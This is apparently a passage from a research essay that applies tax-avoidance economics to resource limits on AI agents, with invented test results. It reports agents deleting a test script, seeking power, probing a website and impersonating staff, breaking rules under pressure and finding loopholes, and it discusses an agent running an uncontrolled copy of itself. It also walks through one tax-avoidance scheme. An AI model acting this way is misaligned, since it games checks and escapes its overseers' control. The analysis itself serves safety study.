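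ln(C / C₀) = (e₀ + β × N) × ln(1 − t) + error

Here C is counted use in a run, and C₀ is the average counted use for the same task and list with no charge. N is 1 if the list is narrow and 0 if it is broad, so the elasticity is e₀ with the broad list and e₀ + β with the narrow one. Kopczuk measured the base by the share of income that people deduct. A similar measure wouldn't work for an agent that uses only owned servers until the charge begins, because both lists would seem to cover everything it uses.

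The company would then run the regression again with total use in place of counted use, and compare the share of tasks completed in each condition. The following results are invented, and assume that a server-hour costs $1 before any charge and that the agent has $60 for each task, which is more than it needs.

| Invented results per task | No charge | 50% charge on owned servers | 50% charge on owned and rented servers |
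|---|---|---|---|
| Counted server-hours | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Uncounted server-hours | 0 | 24 | 6 |
| Total server-hours | 40 | 34 | 26 |
| Leakage | | 80% | 30% |
| Elasticity of counted use | | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Elasticity of total use | | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Tasks completed | 90% | 88% | 79% |

With the narrow list, counted use falls by 30 hours and uncounted use rises by 24, so leakage is 80%. When rentals count too, counted use falls by 20 hours and the agent gets 6 hours from the free service, so leakage drops to 30%. The elasticity of counted use falls from 2 with the narrow list (log(10/40) / log(0.5)) to 1 with the broad one, the same pattern Kopczuk found for reported income. The elasticity of total use rises from 0.23 to 0.62, which is what a company trying to restrain its agent would want.

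The narrow list reduces total computing by only 15% and completed tasks by 2 percentage points, while the broad list reduces them by 35% and 11 points. Counted hours, however, fall by 75% under the narrow list and by 50% under the broad one, so a company that saw only the counted hours and the completed tasks would probably prefer the narrow list. The agent completes almost as many tasks under the narrow list because it still has most of its servers.

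Several practical details would affect the estimates:

- The environment should actually deduct the charge, since the token experiments show how little a mere request may achieve. It could also show the agent its remaining budget after each step, as *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) proposes, so that a weak response isn't just a failure to keep track.
- The agent shouldn't be able to alter the tests that measure its success. In SysAdmin, GPT-5.2 deleted a test script after struggling for 15 turns to set up a server.
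- The count has to include sub-agents, as in Ye and Tan's contracts. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, subtracts each sub-agent's allowance from that of the agent that delegates the work. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could have increased its own budget by delegating. Testers should look for such errors before they trust the totals.
- Leakage is unreliable when counted use barely changes. If it fell by 2 hours and uncounted use rose by 1, with a margin of error of 2 on the rise, leakage could be anywhere from −50% to 150%. Total use would be a better measure in that case.

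### What the test could miss

The most obvious weakness is that an agent can use only the substitutes that the test environment contains. In the example, the test would show 30% leakage with the broad list because one free service was left. If the agent's real workplace also had colleagues willing to lend it their accounts, actual leakage could be much higher. It could also be lower, if renting a server took one command in the test but required a manager's approval at work. Testers could add substitutes one at a time and measure how much each one raises leakage, but they would still have to think of the substitutes first.

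Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Azarm and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by making their simulated computer realistic and reading the models' written reasoning for signs of suspicion. Neither step can rule the problem out, since a model may not mention everything that affects its behaviour. Even an agent that suspects nothing may respond differently when the setting changes slightly, as Haiku did when it had to write code instead of collecting coloured balls.

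Some responses may appear only when a task is long or a lot depends on it. In SysAdmin, models that needed 16 to 20 turns for a task sought power in 8.7% of cases, compared with 1.0% for those that finished within five turns. Confusion may explain part of the increase, particularly in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a test of short, easy tasks could miss much of this behavior. A charge of a few dollars in a simulation may also affect an agent less than a cap that would make it fail an important job. The company could use longer tasks and tighter limits, though it couldn't safely reproduce the highest stakes.

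Finally, the test measures an agent's first response, while the simulated taxpayers learned to shift their income through long practice. An agent that kept learning under a limit might find substitutes it had missed at first. Training can also change behaviour in one setting but not in another. Wang and Xu trained an open model on the coloured balls and reduced its share of purchases made on first sight from 74% to 6%, but the share stayed above 90% when the model had to write working programs. A company would therefore need to repeat the test after further training or a change of model, using the kind of work the agent will do.

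## Does the policy-choice argument carry over to AI agents?

A company that finds its agent getting around a limit might conclude that such limits don't work. An economist who regards the avoidance elasticity as a policy choice would first ask what the limit counts. For AI agents, that argument needs five premises:

1. How much an agent switches to uncounted resources depends on what the limit counts and what the company checks, and not only on the agent's aims.
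2. Whoever designs the limit controls both the counting and the checking.
3. Counting more kinds of resource lowers total leakage.
4. The wider count doesn't cost too much in monitoring and lost work.
5. The company can tolerate the leakage that remains.

If all five premises are true, leakage is a reason to redesign a limit rather than proof that limits fail. This version of the argument extrapolates from Slemrod and Kopczuk's model, and a premise that is true of taxpayers may be false of agents.

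### Aims that a developer can train

Taxpayers' responses clearly depend on the rules. Piketty and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that when the tax base is broad and offers few ways to avoid tax, estimated elasticities are never large, at least in the short or medium run. But tax lawmakers take people's aims as given, whereas AI developers can train an agent's aims. An agent that wanted to respect the purpose of a limit wouldn't use servers that nobody had thought to count. A longer list of resources would still cover only what its writer thought of.

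Suppose an agent replaces 80% of the servers it gives up. If further training makes it do so in only one task out of ten, average leakage falls to 8%, although the company hasn't changed the limit.

Models differ in how they treat a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A new environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000, and its strictest wording required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for an order of toner, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered faster. Under identical conditions, the share of compliant choices ranged from 43.5% for one model to 89.5% for another.

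Developers' descriptions of their own training didn't predict which models would comply. Most models always followed the strict rule when there was no pressure to break it, but many broke it after a manager authorised an exception or an employee mentioned a tight budget. A company that relies on trained aims therefore has to test them under the pressures its agent will face.

The same experiment raises a problem for charges. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, seven of the twelve models complied less often with the strict rule. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. The fine equalled the saving from using the cheapest supplier, so with an audit unlikely, the expected fine was smaller than the saving. A taxpayer in an economic model would make the same calculation, but some of these AI models had followed the rule when the instructions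 didn't mention the fine or the chance of an audit. If a company's agent already follows a plain prohibition, announcing a charge might make the agent comply less often.

These models openly broke a rule, which is different from seeking resources the rule doesn't cover. In 96% of the violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation. The experiment supports the premise that rules matter as well as aims, but it also shows that a stated penalty can have the opposite effect from the one a tax economist would expect.

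### Who decides what counts

In a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, the developer can supply every server, account and tool, and record the use of each. But some sandboxes give agents access to the web, and then the evaluator no longer controls everything they can use. *Our latest work*, a list of publications by the research group Epoch AI, summarizes three incidents in October 2026 that involved the company Trajectory Labs. During an outside evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but didn't obtain any private data.

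An agent that works in ordinary markets can deal with thousands of businesses that don't know about its limit. Its company can still control the bank account it pays from and the logins it receives, but not what a stranger offers it for free. One AI provider also can't set the limits for its competitors' agents. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip are a year or less behind the leading models. A user who dislikes one provider's limit may therefore be able to download a model that has none.

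Governments have the same difficulty with tax. Several countries require advisers or taxpayers to report potentially abusive tax schemes, and the United States introduced the first such rule in 1984. Because nobody can list every scheme in advance, many of these rules use "hallmarks", features that suggest a scheme may be abusive. One hallmark is that the client must keep the scheme secret, and another is that the adviser's fee depends on the tax saved.

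The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommended such rules in 2015 but left countries free to ignore them. *Indicator deep dive* (Michel, 2026), written for the campaign group Tax Justice Network, reports that very few countries acted until the European Union adopted its own directive. A group of governments can therefore widen a tax base that none of them controls alone, but the OECD's recommendation wasn't enough to make that happen.

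Companies could borrow the idea of hallmarks for their own agents, for example by requiring a report whenever an agent gets computing from a supplier it hasn't used before or asks someone not to mention a transaction. This would extend their checks to resources they hadn't listed, but it would still depend on someone seeing the agent's messages.

### Searching for loopholes

Even if the company controls the list, a more capable agent will probably find more substitutes for whatever is on it, so its elasticity of substitution, s, could rise without any change to the rule. Suppose a company has a 50% charge on 95% of its agent's resources, and a better AI model raises s from 3 to 10. In the model of remaining power, the company would have to extend coverage to about 99.8% to keep the agent's power the same.

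Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a language model would find loopholes without being told to look for them. They collected 32 real sets of rules whose loopholes regulators later closed, and removed the corrections. The model wrote plans for doing well under the old rules. A second model simulated and scored the results, and reinforcement learning trained the first model toward plans that scored highly. Each time the model exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it and training continued.

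The model rediscovered 61% of the known loopholes. Without further training, it found 54% when it produced the same number of plans, so it already had most of this ability. It may also have read about some of the loopholes, since they were public. But Liu and colleagues found that closing loopholes one by one never ended the search, because the model moved on to ones that were harder to detect. If an agent did the same, a company's measured leakage could fall much more than its actual leakage.

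Rule-makers can use the same abilities. Liu and colleagues point out that the loopholes their model found also suggest corrections, some of which reformers had already proposed for the real rules. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, describes a precedent in software. Microsoft used a model checker, a program that applies mathematical logic to other programs, to catch faults in device drivers before release.

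Tax law has received more of this attention than most subjects. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) gave two models from 2024 the legal texts behind 36 known American tax schemes, along with a client's situation and goals for each, and asked them to invent a scheme. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5. One of o1-preview's schemes appeared to be new.

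Suppose an investment fund holds two opposite bets, so that one gains whatever the other loses. A taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and one bet gains $1 million while the other loses $1 million. The fund closes the losing bet first, which gives the taxpayer $900,000 of losses to deduct. Other investors then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%, and the fund closes the winning bet. The taxpayer reports only $100,000 of the gain, for a net reported loss of $800,000, although the fund as a whole has lost nothing.

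Anyone looking for schemes must also reject the ones that don't work. Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered each known scheme so that it would certainly fail, then asked newer models whether it was still legally arguable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the 36 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. A tax authority using those models would have needed experts to check the results. Current models are much more capable, but tax advisers can use them too. To make misuse harder, Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only five of the schemes and shared the full set with the US tax authority.

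*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) uses a different method, which starts by translating a selection of tax laws into computer code. A program then generates many ways for a multinational company to arrange its subsidiaries. Each complete arrangement earns the same revenue in the same four countries, so profits after tax should be about equal, but they fell into distinct groups. The most profitable group relied on two provisions of Dutch law that were part of a famous tax avoidance scheme, the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich".

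A company could look for gaps in its own limit in much the same way. It would have copies of the agent do the same job in many different ways. If two copies produced equally good work but one's recorded resource use was a tenth of the other's, the company would examine what that copy had used.

Translating law into code used to be slow and expensive, but AI is making it easier. In *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026), models turned American tax forms into a program of more than 10,000 lines, and the best version calculated all 51 test returns correctly. The best model working without a program calculated 66% correctly. Tax forms are simpler than the laws behind them, and a program that calculates tax correctly doesn't search for loopholes. Still, a company's limit on its agent would probably be far shorter than the tax code, and so easier to translate.

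It isn't clear whether the company or the agent gains more. The agent needs only one gap, while the company has to find nearly all of them. Suppose a limit has 20 gaps and a search finds 60% of them. The company closes 12, and if the agent then searches equally well and independently, it finds about five of the remaining eight. But if the company searches with a copy of the same model, the two searches will probably overlap a lot, and the agent may find very few. The company can also search for as long as it likes before deploying the agent.

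Companies can close the loopholes they find much sooner than governments can. Multinationals used the Double Irish tax loophole from about 2000 to 2020. Some tax loopholes also exist because lobbyists asked for them. Schneier on Security's *Hacking the Tax Code* gives several provisions of the 2017 American tax law as examples. A department in a company might similarly ask for an exemption to help its agent work faster, but managers could end the exemption without new legislation.

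The policy-choice argument could excuse any failure, because a defender could always blame the gaps that remain. A company should therefore decide in advance what result would make it give up. This is hard because the last few resources added to the list can matter most. A sensible test would start with the broadest list the company could realistically enforce. If leakage stayed high, adding more resources one at a time would be unlikely to help.

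### Broader limits and useful work

A broader limit covers more of what an agent needs for its job, so it may stop useful work if the charge stays as high as before. Governments that broaden the tax base often cut the rate at the same time, as the United States did in 1986, and a company could likewise lower the charge when it extends the list of resources covered.

For the agent with a $100,000 budget and s at 3, a charge of about 37% on all resources would leave it with as much power as a 50% charge on 80% of them. Under the narrow charge, the agent uses resources worth $75,000 and the company takes back $25,000. Under the broad one, the agent uses about $63,000 and the company takes back about $37,000. The narrow charge therefore wastes about $12,000 of resources, because it pushes the agent toward a less efficient mix.

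The company could therefore spend up to $12,000 per agent on the extra monitoring without losing money overall. The saving would be about $16,000 if s were 10, but only about $2,600 if s were 1, in which case a narrow limit might be the better choice.

If the company wants to restrain the agent more than it does now, it will probably lose some useful work whichever limit it chooses. A narrow limit may not achieve the reduction. If the agent starts with 40 counted server-hours and leakage is 80%, even banning them would cut its total use by no more than eight hours.

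The company can reduce monitoring costs by ignoring small purchases, but an agent could then split a $3,000 order into four of $750. For most office agents, the saving in paperwork is probably worth that risk.

### Average losses and worst cases

Governments can function despite losing a good deal of tax revenue. Fratrič and colleagues cite an estimate that profit shifting by multinationals still costs governments about 10% of the corporate tax they collect. Governments can make up the difference by borrowing or raising other taxes, and they can sometimes recover unpaid tax years later. The Double Irish cost them billions, but they could carry on much as before once they had closed it.

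A company can recover from some of an agent's failures. If the agent wastes $500 on unnecessary servers, the company can absorb the loss and correct the limit the next day. But if the agent used servers that the limit didn't count to run a copy of itself outside the company's control, correcting the limit wouldn't return the copy to the company's control.

Average leakage is a poor guide to that kind of risk. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, a new limit makes each give up 100 server-hours, and average leakage is 5%. Every agent may have replaced five hours, or 50 agents may have replaced all 100 and the rest none. If these were taxpayers, the treasury would lose the same amount either way. But if a serious cyberattack required 60 extra hours, no agent could carry it out in the first case, and 50 could in the second.

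Rare failures are also hard to find in tests. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering an uncounted route on each task, a test of 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of showing nothing wrong. Over 1,000 tasks, the agent has a 63% chance of discovering the route at least once.

A resource limit doesn't have to prevent every disaster by itself. Suppose the agent would also need a person to approve a payment, and the person wrongly approves one such request in a hundred. If the limit's failures and the person's are independent, the risk falls to one in 100,000 per task, or about 1% over 1,000 tasks. But they may not be independent, because an agent clever enough to find the uncounted servers may also be good at writing a convincing request.

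It is therefore reasonable to assume that a company can tolerate the remaining leakage when the harm is waste or ordinary mistakes. For severe and irreversible harm, the company would need evidence about the worst agents and the worst tasks, which an average elasticity doesn't provide.

### A fixed cap when AI keeps getting cheaper

A limit can also weaken without any avoidance, because agents can do more each year with the same dollar or hour of computing. Roodman and Bye (2026) examined five tests of mathematics, science and games in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September report for Epoch AI. They found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a model could score 75% on a test of graduate-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did it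 for 0.04 cents a question.

Other estimates are lower but still very large. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. The rate also depends on how new the ability is. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first achieves it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They add that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in actual use.

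If a company lets an agent spend $1,000 a month on AI models and wants to hold the agent's ability constant, it would have to cut the cap to about $77 after one year and $6 after two if prices fall 13-fold a year. If prices fall 5-fold a year, it would have to cut the cap to $200 and then $40. Keeping the cap at $1,000 would let the agent do more and more.

Fixed sums in tax law cause similar trouble. Since 1984, single Americans have owed tax on part of their Social Security benefits once their income, under a special formula, passes $25,000. Congress never adjusted this threshold for inflation, so the tax now applies to people with much lower real incomes. That rule has become stricter with time, whereas a fixed cap on an agent becomes looser. The American petrol tax is a closer match because it has also weakened. Congress set it at 18.4 cents a gallon in 1993, and inflation took about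 three decades to halve its real value. At Roodman and Bye's rate, the price of a given AI ability halves in a little over three months.

In the model of remaining power, a limit that halved an agent's power would lose all its effect in those three months if the agent spent its whole budget on AI models. Most agents also need things whose prices fall more slowly or not at all, such as stock, deliveries and people's time. If AI models took a fifth of the budget and s were 1, the agent's power would grow by about 67% a year, and the limit's effect would last around 16 months.

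Counting computing power instead of dollars solves only part of the problem. The 2026 American chip rule uses a measure of chip speed, which adjusts for faster chips but not for better models. It can also miss other hardware improvements, because running an agent depends on memory and connections between chips as well as raw speed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. On those figures, a unit of raw computing capacity could support about 77% more agent work at the end of the year than at the start.

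The company could index its cap to the price of AI, as many governments index tax brackets to inflation. It would have to choose which index to use, because prices have fallen at different rates for different abilities. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. If the company's index assumed a 7-fold fall but the price of the agent's work fell 16-fold, as it might for mathematics, the agent could still do more than twice as much each year as the year before.

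A better method might be to test every few months what an agent can accomplish within its cap, and lower the cap if that has grown too much. The tests would also show improvements that a price index leaves out, such as better planning.

Whether the cap should fall depends on which danger the company wants to prevent. If the danger is that an agent could outperform people who also use AI, such as the staff defending a computer network, a falling cap might be stricter than necessary, because those people's abilities are growing too. That growth offsets nothing when the danger is that an agent could complete a fixed task, such as designing a toxin, so the cap should reflect the full growth in the agent's ability.

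### Closed settings, open markets and highly capable agents

The argument works best in a closed setting, where the company supplies all the resources and can measure total use as well as counted use. If an agent replaces 80% of the counted resources it gives up with an uncounted one, the company can add that resource to the limit, run the test again and see whether total use falls. Mistakes there usually do little harm, and the company can change the rule the same day. If the setting really is closed, leakage is therefore a good reason to redesign the limit.

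In large open markets, the argument is sound for the resources a company controls, such as its agent's accounts and budget, but much weaker for the total power of all agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents in the near future if they run on cheap models. If one provider limits its agents and customers move to another provider, the leakage resembles deposits moving between tax havens. Fixing this would take an agreement among providers or governments, because the first provider can't do it by improving its own list. The history of tax reporting suggests that few would join a voluntary agreement.

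For highly capable agents, the argument doesn't justify relying on a resource limit to prevent a catastrophe. Such an agent might find substitutes that neither the company nor its search tools had considered, and a single substitute could be enough to cause one. Low leakage in tests would also be less reassuring, since the agent might recognise the test or might not need the substitute until later. A leaky limit could still help by slowing the agent down or making its activity easier to notice. But a company that couldn't tolerate a single failure would need other safeguards that work even when the limit doesn't. If it had none, it would have a strong reason not to deploy the agent.
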